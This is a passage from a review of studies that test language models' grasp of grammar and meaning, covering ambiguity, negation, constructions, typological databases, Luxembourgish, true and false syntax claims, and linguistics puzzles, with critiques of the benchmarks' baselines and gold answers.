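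The seven models as a group did no better than chance, and they did worse with long replies than with one-word ones. ChatGPT-4 scored highest, at 83%, followed by Llama 2 and Falcon at 66%. The models also changed their answers when asked again. Bard, the least consistent, gave the same answer all three times on 66% of items. People scored about 90% and rarely changed their answers. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models didn't understand language as people do.

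Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the questions again in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*. In December 2025, OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-5 got every item right. Of 120 new human participants, those who could see the text and the question together scored 85%, while those who saw the question only after the text had disappeared scored 73%. Even the older Llama 2, which had often answered wrongly when asked, gave the correct answer ("yes" or "no") a higher probability than the wrong one on every item.

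This failure has gone, at least on these items, but the questions had been public for a long time, which weakens the perfect scores as evidence. Rakshit and colleagues wrote new sentences for another part of their study in case models had seen the old ones in training, but they reused the original comprehension questions. Questions with new names and verbs in the same patterns would be a more convincing test.

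Tests can also rule out help from general knowledge by using implausible sentences. If a model reads "The patient operated on the surgeon" and says that the surgeon held the scalpel, it has ignored the grammar. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) admitted only models that scored at least 70% on implausible sentences and could also do simple arithmetic. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and four others qualified, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did not. But the study had to drop double-object sentences, such as "The cook gave the guest the soup", because the seven models didn't handle them reliably. Swapping the last two nouns gives "The cook gave the soup the guest", which literally means that the soup received the guest. Many people would also assume that was a mistake and read it the sensible way, so a model's "error" here may be a reasonable guess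 about what the writer meant.

### Choosing a reading and listing the readings

Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024), in *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models*, tested whether models prefer the same reading as people. They took 153 sentences, mostly from logic puzzles in a law school admission test, and wrote two statements for each, one per reading. For example, given the sentence "There are exactly six chairs evenly spaced around a circular table", the model had to say whether the chairs were more likely all around the same table or not. They also asked the question without the sentence, to measure how much general knowledge contributed.

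| Model | With the sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 58% | 67% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 88% | 70% |
| text-davinci-003 | 91% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 98% | 75% |
| People | 90% | not tested |

Guessing would score 50%, but GPT-4 scored 75% without reading the sentence. Its skill with scope is fairly measured by the rise from 75% to 98%, which is still large. The small Llama model did better without the sentence, so its 58% is no evidence that it understood anything. On a larger set of 837 sentences, GPT-4 scored 96%, although it had drafted much of that set.

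Picking the likelier reading doesn't show that a model knows about the other one. Kamath and colleagues therefore also looked at what models expect to come next. "Bachi usually meets two professors" allows the follow-up "He likes those two professors" (F₁), if the pair is always the same, and also "It's a different pair each time" (F₂). A control sentence S_c, such as "Bachi usually meets the same two professors", allows only F₁. A model that has both readings of the ambiguous sentence S should shift some probability towards F₂ when it reads S instead of S_c. The score measures that shift:

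α = [log P(F₁ | S_c) − log P(F₂ | S_c)] − [log P(F₁ | S) − log P(F₂ | S)]

A positive α means the model treats the ambiguous sentence as more compatible with F₂. For text-davinci-003, α was positive on all 29 items of a small handmade set and on 90% of a larger set of 110. For the smallest GPT-2, α was positive on only 52% of the 29.

A year earlier, *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its benchmark, AmbiEnt, has 1,645 inference pairs, 35% of them ambiguous. One premise is "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car", which can express a worry or break bad news. Models had to write out the readings of the ambiguous sentence and what followed from each. Human judges accepted GPT-4's answers 32% of the time, compared with 90% for the linguists' answers. The 32% is a rough figure because it is based on 50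 examples.

GPT-4 also had to mark statements about the possible readings of sentences as true or false. It got 63% right, where guessing gives 50%, and its answers often contradicted each other. For 76% of the ambiguous sentences with two readings, it agreed that the sentence could have either meaning, but also that it could only have the first and that it could only have the second.

Kamath and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the tasks differ. A model's predictions may reflect both readings even if the model is bad at describing them, much as Hu and Levy found for grammaticality. The test sentences also differ. Only about 20 of AmbiEnt's 579 ambiguous sentences involve scope, and most depend on word meaning or on what a speaker implies. Both explanations seem right, and together they explain most of the apparent conflict. GPT-4 could choose the reading most people prefer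 but was bad at saying what else a sentence could mean.

Languages differ in the scope readings they allow, so a test in more than one language needs care. Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, gave models short stories followed by sentences such as "Every child climbed a tree" in English and Chinese. Most theories hold that the Chinese sentence can't mean that all the children climbed the same tree. Only the two BERT models treated that reading as less likely in Chinese than in English, and several others leaned the opposite way. All seven models were old or small, and the largest were Llama models with 7 billion parameters. The item also has the same flaw as the example of the class where everyone failed, because both readings are true if all the children climbed one tree. "A child climbed every tree" avoids this, because only one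 reading is true if different children climbed different trees.

### Ambiguity in current models

The 32% from AmbiEnt shouldn't be treated as a current figure, because the newer studies don't repeat its tests. These studies test what models do when a person's request is ambiguous, and the results are still poor. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (November 2026) gave ambiguous requests to four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without mentioning the ambiguity. The models could question a simulated user for up to ten turns, but they mostly tried to solve the problem in their first reply and often assumed the wrong reading. On the hardest benchmark, they made at least one wrong assumption in most conversations. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise ambiguity in factual questions but rarely ask the user to clarify.

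Even a model that tries to cover every reading tends to miss some. *AMBROSIA* (2024) is a set of ambiguous questions for a model to turn into database queries. "What does every clinic offer?", for example, could mean the services that all clinics share or a separate list for each clinic. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) reports that GPT-5.4 covered all the readings of only 8.4% of these questions with little reasoning and 16.0% with a lot. A wrong query counts as a missed reading, so the score also depends on how well the model writes queries, though that probably isn't the main problem for such a strong model.

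Models do much better when someone tells them what to look for. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) planted three ambiguities in each business task, gave the models a list of ambiguity types and asked for exactly three. About 92% of the types that Claude 4.5 Sonnet named were correct. Many of these were vague definitions or inconsistent facts, which are easier to find than a scope ambiguity. Users also don't normally know how many ambiguities there are.

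So models still fail to point out ambiguity unless asked. That isn't always a fault, since people who hear "Every farmer owns a donkey" don't stop to ask whether it's the same donkey. But when someone asks a chatbot what a sentence means and it confidently gives one reading, there may be others.

### Negation and quantifiers

A single "not" can reverse what follows from a sentence, and early models often ignored it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises tests from 2023 in which GPT-3 and related models were insensitive to negation, and larger models did no better or even worse. Only training on instructions helped. Other models gave negation too much weight. MNLI contains pairs like "I don't care" and "I care", which led McCoy and colleagues to warn that a model could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the premise has a negation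 and the conclusion doesn't. A model using that rule would score well without understanding what "not" applies to.

Language models still have trouble with negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compared plain and negated versions of the same prompt. After "A robin is a", a model should prefer "bird" to "tree", and after "A robin is not a", it should prefer "tree". Most models were nearly perfect on the plain prompts, but all were significantly worse on the negated ones. Negation did change their internal scores, but not enough to change which word scored higher. Disabling parts of the model that supplied a shortcut answer improved the results, which suggests that the models have learned something about negation that the shortcuts override.

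This kind of test shares a weakness with string probabilities. People seldom write "A robin is not a tree", so a model trained to predict text is likely to give it a low probability even though it is true. A direct question would be fairer, but its wording also matters. The July 2026 study of probability words asked yes-or-no questions and found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the negation was a prefix or the word "not", as in "impossible" and "not possible", although the content was the same.

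Quantifiers such as "every", "some", "few" and "most" support different inferences. If every student passed, then every tall student passed. If most students passed, it doesn't follow that most tall students did, because the tall ones might be the ones who failed. Scope tests don't check these inferences. Kamath and colleagues' larger set includes 184 sentences that combine a quantifier with negation, such as "I didn't pass all of my exams", but a model can choose the right reading without knowing what follows from "few" or "most". GPT-4's high score on scope is therefore no reason to trust a current chatbot's inferences from those words, which need a separate test.

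### Meaning that comes from the construction

In "He hammered the metal flat", no single word means that the hammering made the metal flat. That meaning comes from the construction, a pattern of words that has its own meaning. "I bought the apples fresh" has the same sequence of word types, but it means that the apples were already fresh when I bought them, not that buying them made them fresh.

Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, used such pairs to test whether models can tell the constructions apart. They tested eight constructions with real sentences, many of which contain unusual words, and generated conclusions like "The hammering did not cause the metal to become flat". They did the same with look-alike sentences that have a different meaning. The human figures are the rates at which a second annotator from the research team agreed with the label.

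| Model | Familiar constructions (435 pairs) | Look-alikes (99 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 58% |
| o1 | 90% | 46% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 74% | 52% |
| Human agreement | 90% | 83% |

The models tended to give the look-alikes the meaning of the more common construction. GPT-4o, for example, rejected the conclusion that the apples were completely fresh before the purchase. Three worked examples raised its score on the familiar constructions to 96% but left it at 57% on the look-alikes. One look-alike pairs "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" with the conclusion that burying the scholars caused them to be alive. General knowledge should be enough to reject that, so subtle grammar can't be the only reason for the low scores on the look-alikes.

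The two OpenAI models dropped by 30 to 44 points, which is too much to blame on a few doubtful labels, though someone might reasonably object that buying apples fresh doesn't make them *completely* fresh. The test is still small. It has 99 pairs, the annotators disagreed on 17% of them, and o1 saw only some of the familiar pairs. o1-mini's perfect score on the comprehension questions doesn't settle whether models confuse these constructions, because those questions use ordinary active and passive sentences. The models tested date from 2024, and rerunning the 99 pairs could easily show whether 2026 models still make these mistakes.

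### When competent speakers disagree

All these tests need a gold answer, and on some items competent speakers don't agree on one. Liu and colleagues asked nine crowdworkers to give a single label to each of their ambiguous premise-conclusion pairs, as in ordinary inference tests. For the premise "John and Anna are married" and the conclusion "John and Anna are not a couple", five chose "left open" and four chose "contradiction". With "married to each other" in the premise, all nine chose "contradiction".

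Over all the ambiguous pairs, the workers' agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.12. It rose to 0.67 once the researchers replaced each ambiguous sentence with versions that had one meaning. Most of the workers could also see all the readings when shown them. The disagreement was thus mostly about which reading to answer for, and much less about what the words could mean. (The workers were generous, though. They also accepted 47% of the decoy readings, which were machine-made paraphrases.)

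A single gold answer distorts the score on such items. If the majority's "left open" is the gold answer for John and Anna, a tenth speaker who answers like the other nine would be marked right 5 times in 9, or 56%. On a test made up of such items, a model scoring 56% could be as competent as any speaker. A model that always gave the majority's answer would score 100% without understanding the sentences better than the speakers do. This is one reason GPT-4 could beat people by 98% to 90% on scope, where the gold answers were also majority votes. Kamath and colleagues limited the problem by dropping sentences on which fewer than 75% of people agreed. That makes the scores easier to interpret, but it removes the sentences people are most likely to argue about, including in court, where judges have begun asking chatbots what words mean.

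Disagreement can also arise when people infer more than a sentence says. One of Dentella and colleagues' items says that Cleo and Alice were kissed by Mary and asks whether Mary was kissed. The gold answer is "no", but kissing is often mutual. Rakshit and colleagues count such verbs, including "hug" and "greet", in 40% of the questions, and both people and the weaker models made more errors on these questions. Someone who answers "yes" may understand the grammar and be making a reasonable guess about the scene.

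The strict scoring underrated long replies the most. Rakshit and colleagues had 350 people judge the models' 840 long answers again, and changed a score only if at least 80% of the judges disagreed with it. This changed 191 answers from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong, raising the models' overall accuracy on long replies by about 16 percentage points. In one answer marked wrong, Mistral had been given a text saying that Molly saw Mary hugging John and that Mary hugged Molly. Asked whether Molly hugged John, it replied that the text didn't give enough information to tell.

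## Testing factual statements about grammar

When linguists have already answered a question about a language, researchers can use the published answer to grade a model's response. Some have turned databases of the world's languages into multiple-choice questions, and others have taken statements from journal articles and mixed in false ones.

### Questions from a world atlas

The World Atlas of Language Structures is a free online database in which linguists have recorded how 2,660 languages differ on 192 features, such as the order of adjective and noun. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) turned each feature into a question with a fixed set of answers. One question is "How are the concepts of 'hand' and 'arm' expressed in the X language?" The model must choose between one word for both and a separate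 word for each.

The models were asked each question about every language for which the Atlas has an answer, and had to pick an option without explaining it. The Atlas holds 76,475 answers, an average of 29 per language, which is about 15% of what a complete table would need.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.234 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 0.246 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.265 |
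| GPT-4o | 0.367 |
| Always giving the feature's commonest answer | 0.539 |

All three models beat guessing, the two open ones only narrowly, and all three scored far below the last baseline. But that baseline relies on counting the Atlas's own entries to find the most common answer for each feature, and the models are given only the options, without those counts.

Suppose the Atlas covered 600 languages for "hand" and "arm", and 400 of them had separate words (invented figures). Answering "separate" every time would score 67% without any knowledge of a particular language. A model with the right information on 150 of the languages that answered at random for the other 450 would average 62.5%. It would score below the baseline even though its answers for 150 languages were informative.

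So a score below the baseline shows that GPT-4o guesses badly when it lacks the answer, not that it has no information about individual languages. Arčon and colleagues conclude that the models capture the dominant patterns across languages but miss the finer distinctions. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the scores, because a model that defaulted to the dominant pattern whenever it was unsure would at least come close to the baseline. For a question about an obscure language, the most common answer in the Atlas would be a better guess than GPT-4o's answer.

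Some of the models' errors may come from the answer options. One question has five labels for the size of a language's consonant inventory, from "small" to "large", but the prompt doesn't define them numerically. A model could count the consonants correctly and still choose the wrong label. The overall average also gives every feature the same weight, although the Atlas covers one word-order feature for 1,518 languages and another for only five.

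Results differ between areas of grammar. GPT-4o came within 3% of the baseline on features of nouns, such as how a language marks the plural, but fell 47% short on the structure of noun phrases and 59% short on sign languages. Arčon and colleagues suspected that models do better on topics that people write about more online. GPT-4o's accuracy in an area rose with the number of Google hits for the area's features (a correlation of 0.715), but Llama's accuracy showed no such link (0.045). The comparison covered only nine areas, so neither figure is strong evidence.

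Arčon and colleagues used GPT-4o to represent the state of the art, but it came out in May 2024 and was nearly two years old when their paper appeared. Newer models have since solved the comprehension questions that earlier ones often got wrong, so a 2024 model's score is weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026. The models tested also had to answer without reasoning first. Because the Atlas is online, a chatbot with web access could look up the answers, and a newer model might score highly only because it had memorised them. Arčon and colleagues reworded the Atlas's more cryptic labels, partly to limit the effect of memorisation, and they think the low scores make memorisation unlikely for the models they tested.

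A higher overall score could also hide poor performance on unusual languages. Taguchi and Sproat (2026), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, tested models with invented languages and found that they handled patterns common among the world's languages much more easily than rare ones. People who ask a chatbot about a little-known language may be interested specifically in its rare features.

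### Well-documented and poorly documented languages

GPT-4o averaged 0.367, but its results varied widely between languages. To compare languages fairly, Arčon and colleagues used a sample of 100 that the Atlas's editors had chosen for their variety, each with answers for 95 to 159 features. GPT-4o answered 70% of the questions correctly for Hebrew and for English, but only 28% for Imonda, spoken in Papua New Guinea, and 25% for Maricopa, spoken in Arizona. Guessing would get about 25% on the whole test.

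Arčon and colleagues graded languages by digital presence on a six-level scale, from those with almost no digital text to the seven best supported, which include Spanish. They computed the rank correlation ρ between accuracy and digital presence. A ρ of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Across the 100 languages, ρ was 0.734 for GPT-4o, 0.710 for Llama and 0.598 for Gemma.

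Across all the languages in the Atlas, ρ was only about 0.2 for each model, which doesn't contradict the stronger result. For many languages, the Atlas covers only a few features, so their accuracy figures are mostly noise. Some 2,191 languages also share the lowest level of the scale, so it can't rank them against each other.

Arčon and colleagues compared how well eight properties of the 100 languages predict a model's accuracy on them. The size of the language's Wikipedia was the best predictor for all three models, followed by the six-level scale and then similarity to English. Language family was the weakest. A model seems to gain little from training on related languages if its training data contains little text in the language itself.

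Digital presence also predicted scores on MultiBLiMP, but those tests measure how well a model uses a language, which requires text in that language. To answer a question from the Atlas, a model needs text about the language, which is often in English. Wikipedia size measures only the amount of text in a language, though languages with more of it probably also have more text written about them. Testing languages that have a thorough published grammar but almost no other text would help separate the two effects.

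Even for English, Gemma 3 answered only 39% of Arčon and colleagues' questions correctly, although its base version had given the grammatical sentence a higher probability in nearly all of MultiBLiMP's English agreement pairs.

### A grammar of Luxembourgish

Questions from an atlas cover many languages, each in little detail. *Do Large Language Models Grasp The Grammar?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead tests one low-resource language, Luxembourgish, in more depth, using a published grammar. GPT-5 extracted 673 grammar points from the book, wrote 2,040 example sentences for them and made ungrammatical versions of the sentences.

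The test had four tasks. In the first, a model received a sentence with its English translation and chose which of two grammar points it illustrated. In the second, it received a grammar point and chose a sentence that illustrated it. In the third, it chose, from four grammar points, the two that a pair of sentences illustrated. In the last, it chose the grammatical sentence from a minimal pair. The table shows four of the 13 models.

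| Model | Choose the rule | Choose the sentence | Find two rules of four | Choose within a minimal pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 95% | 91% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking (80 billion parameters) | 95% | 95% | 91% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 88% | 95% | 84% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 88% | 59% | 43% | 51% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the first and last tasks. The large models matched rules to sentences almost perfectly but could hardly tell a correct sentence from an incorrect one. GPT-5 might explain a Luxembourgish rule well to a learner but be nearly useless for checking an exercise on that rule.

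The scores on the first task overstate how well the models know Luxembourgish. The smallest Llama got 88%, although it hardly knows the language. Its translations scored 1.7 out of 100 for overlap with the reference translations, compared with 39.3 for GPT-5. The prompt included the English translation, so a model could often match a description to the meaning of the sentence without reading the Luxembourgish.

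The 61% is also doubtful because GPT-5 checked its own example sentences. It judged 94% of them grammatical, but a model that scores 61% at spotting errors is a poor checker. Local volunteers reviewed a sample of 50 to 100 sentences and found that 98% contained the intended grammar point. However, 32% of the generated sentences broke the Eifeler Regel, a rule that drops a final "n" before certain sounds. In "de klengen Hond" ("the small dog"), for example, the article loses its "n" before the "k", while the adjective keeps its "n" before the "H".

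Li and colleagues still counted such sentences as correct because they weren't testing that rule. So in many pairs, the "grammatical" sentence probably contained an error too, and a model that knew Luxembourgish well could reasonably have rejected both. A Luxembourgish speaker needs to correct the sentences before anyone can say how good GPT-5 is at this task.

The evidence that reasoning improves the results is thin, though Li and colleagues see it as promising. On minimal pairs, the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next scored 58% and the ordinary version 57%.

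### Giving a model the grammar to read

If models do badly on little-known languages because they have read little about them, giving them a reference grammar should help. Yang, Hammerly and colleagues tested this in *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists* (September 2026), using 25 grammars of languages from 14 families. They checked the answers against Grambank, another database, which covers 195 features in 2,467 languages.

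One Grambank feature is whether a language has definite or specific articles. A human coder reads a grammar of the language and enters 1 for yes, 0 for no, or a question mark if the grammar doesn't give enough information to decide. For Aiton, a language spoken in Assam, the coder entered 1 and cited an example in which a small word after "minister" marks it as "the minister". Yang and colleagues gave models the same task. A model first read an overview of the grammar and planned which sections it needed. It then searched and read for up to ten rounds, citing the passages it relied on, and finally checked its own conclusion.

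The tests covered four open models with up to 31 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Models given a grammar to read clearly outscored the same models answering from memory. The best weighted F1 score was 70.7 out of 100. This score reflects both how many cases of each answer the model found and how often it was right when it gave that answer. Always giving Grambank's most common value scored 62.5.

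Yang and colleagues describe this as high agreement with the experts. The models scored eight points higher than a baseline that doesn't read the book, which is a real but modest gain. They tended to do well in the same areas of grammar as the baseline, which suggests that they still relied partly on general expectations about languages. These were not the strongest models of 2026, and a larger one might do better.

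Some of the errors came from the search. For Japhug, a language of Sichuan, the question was about nouns that are derived from verbs and refer to the object of the action. The grammar discusses these under "object participles", but the model read the sections on derived nouns and missed them. A human reader could make the same mistake, but a trained linguist knows both terms and would probably look under each.

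The models also did poorly on questions that the experts had left open with a question mark. Yang and colleagues examined one model's errors on these items. In 67% of the errors, the model answered that the feature was absent, and in 31% that it was present. A chatbot asked about an incomplete grammar may therefore answer "no" when the grammar doesn't cover the feature.

### True and false statements from a syntax journal

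Databases record facts that linguists have put into fixed categories. *The Linguist's Lie Detector* (Catalán Gris, Gerdes and Lee, 2026) instead tests the kind of claim that linguists argue for in print. It takes 235 statements from 11 articles on syntax in the journal *Glossa*, treats them as true, and uses AI models to write false counterparts. It then tests whether eight models can tell the true statements from the false ones.

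Writing a good false statement is hard because the wording might give the answer away. One true statement is that all intransitive verbs in Warlpiri, an Australian language, combine with an absolutive subject. This means that the subject of a verb like "sleep" has the same form as the object of a verb like "hit", while the subject of "hit" takes the ergative form. The false counterpart is that all intransitive verbs combine with an ergative subject. The instructions for writing these counterparts ruled out words such as "no" and "not".

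A follow-up in June 2026, Catalán Gris and Gerdes's *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, looked more closely at GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025. It gives the model's recall, the share of true statements that it accepted, and its specificity, the share of false statements that it rejected. Accuracy combines the two:

accuracy = (recall × number of true statements + specificity × number of false statements) / number of all statements

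In the follow-up, GPT-5.2 correctly judged 52% of 235 true statements (recall) and 92% of 235 false statements (specificity). Overall, it was right on about 339 of 470 statements, or 72%.

The original study reported 75% accuracy, but on a different mix of true and false statements. According to the follow-up, each true statement had two false versions, one written by GPT-5.2 and one by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so 235 of the 705 statements were true and 470 were false. A recall of 52% on the true statements and a specificity of 87% on the false ones give 531 right answers out of 705, which matches the reported 75%.

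| | Original study | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | 235 | 235 |
| False statements | 470 | 235 |
| GPT-5.2: true statements accepted | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2: false statements rejected | 87% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2: accuracy | 75% | 72% |
| Accuracy of always answering "false" | 67% | 50% |

A program that called every statement false would have scored within eight points of GPT-5.2 in the original study, but 22 points below it in the follow-up. GPT-5.2's 72% in the follow-up is therefore much better evidence of knowledge than its 75% in the original.

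The choice of measure also decides which model looks best. GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy of the eight models, but Gemini 3 Flash had the highest F1 score, 0.66. For true statements, F1 combines recall with precision, the share of accepted statements that really are true:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the original study, GPT-5.2 had a precision of 68% and an F1 of about 0.59. Accepting every statement would give a recall of 100% and a precision of one third, for an F1 of 0.5. Gemini's F1 of 0.66 is well above that baseline but far from mastery.

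### Why GPT-5.2 rejected true statements

GPT-5.2 rejected 48% of the true statements. In the follow-up, it answered "false" to about 330 of the 470 statements, and about 113 of those, or a third, were true. When it answered "true", it was right 87% of the time. On claims like these, GPT-5.2 is therefore more reliable when it answers "true" than when it answers "false". Early GPT-3 models showed the opposite bias, towards "yes", when asked about single sentences.

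Catalán Gris and Gerdes checked whether the wording of the statements explained the results. They trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones by word patterns, and none scored above 51%, where guessing gives 50%. This rules out obvious cues but not subtle ones, because 88 statements are too few for such classifiers to learn much. One possible cue is how sweeping a claim is. For example, the strict opposite of "Basque agentive verbs usually occur with an ergative subject" is that none do, and a model could reject that as too absolute without knowing any Basque.

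They also replaced the false statements with plain negations, such as "In Warlpiri, intransitive verbs do not combine with an absolutive subject." GPT-5.2 scored 70% on this version, about the same as before, so the word "not" had little effect on its accuracy.

Changing how they presented the statements had more effect. When GPT-5.2 received ten statements at once, it accepted 69% of the true ones, up from 52%, but rejected only 81% of the false ones, down from 92%. Accuracy rose slightly, to 75%. However, unlike the single-statement prompt, the list prompt included an instruction to allow for interpretations that depend on the theoretical framework. That instruction alone could have made GPT-5.2 more willing to accept a claim.

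Showing GPT-5.2 a true statement beside its false counterpart and asking for the better one raised the score to between 78% and 81%, depending on the order. If it had judged the two separately and tossed a coin whenever it gave both the same verdict, it would have picked the true one 72% of the time. The comparison therefore revealed some knowledge that didn't show in the separate verdicts. As with minimal pairs, though, someone checking a claim usually doesn't have its counterpart to compare it with. Position also affected the choices. Given two unrelated true statements, GPT-5.2 favoured one position, picking the statement there about 61% of the time.

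Catalán Gris and Gerdes conclude that caution, more than ignorance, explains why GPT-5.2 accepts so few true statements. The list result supports this, since the model accepted many more of the same statements under a different prompt. But caution explains only how the errors divide between true and false statements. Even in the list, where GPT-5.2 was less cautious, a quarter of its verdicts were wrong.

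Models also differ in how cautious they are. Yang and colleagues had models check proposed universals, such as the claim that subjects nearly always come before objects, against grammars of ten languages. When given the grammar text, GPT-5.4 mini judged the evidence insufficient for eight of the ten languages on average, while Gemma 4 did so for only about one.

GPT-5.2's stated confidence was somewhat useful for identifying the answers that most need checking. When Catalán Gris and Gerdes kept only the answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.75, accuracy rose from 72% to 83%. They warn against reading the confidence scores as probabilities.

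### When the gold answer depends on a theory

Some of GPT-5.2's errors on false statements clearly come from the model rather than the gold answers. For example, it accepted the claim that some intransitive verbs in Samoan combine with an ergative subject, citing "split/optional ergative marking". According to the gold answer, these subjects are always absolutive. Optional ergative marking normally means that the subject of a transitive verb like "hit" can appear without its ergative marker. It doesn't follow that the subject of an intransitive verb like "sleep" can have one, so the model's reason is wrong even if Samoan has an exception.

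A less clear item is the statement "Minimize Domains (MiD) may favor P-omission," which was marked as false. Minimize Domains is a proposed principle that speakers prefer to keep related words close together so that listeners can link them quickly. P-omission means leaving out a preposition, as when someone answers "Who did you talk to?" with "Mary" instead of "To Mary". GPT-5.2 accepted the statement on the grounds that dropping a preposition makes the domain smaller.

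Catalán Gris and Gerdes call this a fictitious justification. It looks more like a sensible inference from the definition, and a reader would need to know how a particular article applies the principle to see why it is wrong. The item doesn't name that article, and its claim that the principle "may" favour omission is hard to refute. Catalán Gris and Gerdes concede a similar problem with a vague claim that ways of emphasising truth in Spanish, English and German "appear related on a superficial level". GPT-5.2's response described that claim as hard to falsify, which seems right.

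The true statements have this problem too, because the test treats any claim in a peer-reviewed article as a fact. For example, it labels "Spanish verum cannot stem from sentence mood" as false. Verum is emphasis on the truth of a sentence, as in "I *did* lock the door". The item negates a claim from an article called "A sentence mood account for Spanish verum". That claim is one linguist's proposal, and a linguist with a different account would mark the item as true.

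Another false item is that embedded gapping is ungrammatical in Spanish. Gapping leaves out a repeated verb, as in "Ann ordered tea and Bill coffee". In embedded gapping, the clause with the missing verb is inside another clause, as in "Ann ordered tea and I think Bill coffee". Many syntacticians have held that languages don't allow this, and the item comes from an article that tested Spanish speakers because the question was open. A model that has learned the older view could therefore judge the item true.

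Catalán Gris and Gerdes acknowledge that truth in linguistics depends on the framework. It's unclear how much of the 48% this accounts for, but linguists from several schools could help find out by judging the 470 statements without seeing the articles. If they also rejected many of the "true" ones, GPT-5.2's recall would look much better. Naming the source in each statement would help too, because "Kocher argues that Spanish verum can stem from sentence mood" is true or false whether or not the argument is right.

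Databases have this problem too. Yang and colleagues note that critics have found a small percentage of inaccurate entries in databases like the Atlas, and that fixed codes hide real differences between languages. In one case from their error analysis, the correct answer depends on a choice of category. In Papuan Malay, the words *suda*, *masi* and *blum* mean roughly "already", "still" and "not yet". The model classed them as auxiliary verbs and was marked wrong, because the linguist who wrote the grammar calls them adverbs. If another linguist had written that grammar and called them auxiliaries, the same answer might have been marked right.

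## Analysing unfamiliar language data

To answer the linguist's question about forty words from fieldwork, a model has to split the words into parts, guess what each part does and check the guess against the rest of the data. It can't answer by recalling a published grammar.

### A miniature puzzle

School students do a small version of this work in linguistics olympiads. The UK Linguistics Olympiad used a puzzle in 2018 about Gilbertese, a language of Kiribati in the Pacific. Majmudar, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Rosetta to Match-Up*, reprint it. Five of its ten sentences are enough for one of the questions:

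| Gilbertese | English |
|---|---|
| A tekateka irarikin te auti aiine | Women are sitting next to the house |
| I takaakaro ŋai | I am playing |
| A takaakaro inanon te titooa ataei | Children are playing in the store |
| E nakonako te aiine | A woman is walking |
| Ko tekateka ŋkoe ningaabong | You will sit tomorrow |

The task is to translate "Women will play tomorrow".

- **The verb:** Both sentences about playing contain *takaakaro*, and both about sitting contain *tekateka*. The verb for sitting is the same in "are sitting" and "will sit", so it doesn't change for the future.
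- **The subject:** *Te aiine* is "a woman" and *aiine* alone is "women". The first word of the sentence also changes, from *E* for one person to *A* for several.
- **The time:** In the other sentences the subject comes after the verb, so *ŋkoe* in the last one is "you", which leaves *ningaabong* for "tomorrow".
- **The order:** The last sentence puts the time after the subject.

The answer is *A takaakaro aiine ningaabong*, which matches the official solution. Students at the two easiest levels averaged 34% and 59% on the puzzle.

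Fieldwork is harder than solving a linguistics puzzle, because a puzzle-setter chooses examples that lead to one answer, while a fieldworker's notes may contain gaps and mishearings.

### Sentence trees and invented sound systems

The 2025 reports of expert-level analysis came from a study in which Beguš and colleagues gave 120 items to four models. These were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, the largest Llama 3.1 and a September 2024 preview of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons step by step before replying.

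Ninety of the items were new English sentences, and the models had to draw tree diagrams of their structure. Thirty of the sentences were ambiguous, and thirty had a phrase nested inside another of the same kind. The other thirty had a phrase outside its usual place, as in "When do you think she will arrive?", where "when" belongs with "arrive". The last 30 items were invented sound systems, each with 40 made-up words, and the models had to state the rule that the words followed. (The University of California's account, by Jason Pohl, mentions 120 sentences, which seems to count the sound systems as sentences.)

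Three graduate students in linguistics marked every answer right or wrong, and the majority verdict counted. They marked only the skill under test, so an answer could pass despite other mistakes. One test sentence, "Eliza wanted her cast out", can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed or a woman expelled. Beguš and colleagues count o1's two syntax trees for it as correct overall, although o1 labelled "out" as an adjective, which is not standard.

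| Subtask | o1 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Draw both readings of an ambiguous sentence | 63% | 33% or less |
| Draw nested phrases | 87% | about 36% |
| Draw a phrase that has moved | 93% | 20% to 27% |
| Say which sounds change, and into what | about 68% | about 68% (GPT-4 and Llama 3.1) |
| Say where in a word the change happens | 63% | below 14% |

The study also tested whether the models could identify ambiguous sentences and recursive ones (those containing nested phrases of the same kind), but those scores mean little. Every sentence in the ambiguity set was ambiguous, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In the recursion set, o1 wrongly classified 3 of the 30 sentences as non-recursive, and the other three models made no mistakes.

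Identifying which sounds change was also fairly easy, because the prompt listed the sounds to look at. Finding where the change happens is closer to what a fieldworker does. In one invented language, consonants like "f" and "s" double between vowels, as in "affo" and "amessi". Only o1 found this rule. GPT-4 answered that they double before unstressed vowels, although the data didn't mark stress. Llama 3.1 answered that consonants double before any vowel, which the word "hao" contradicts.

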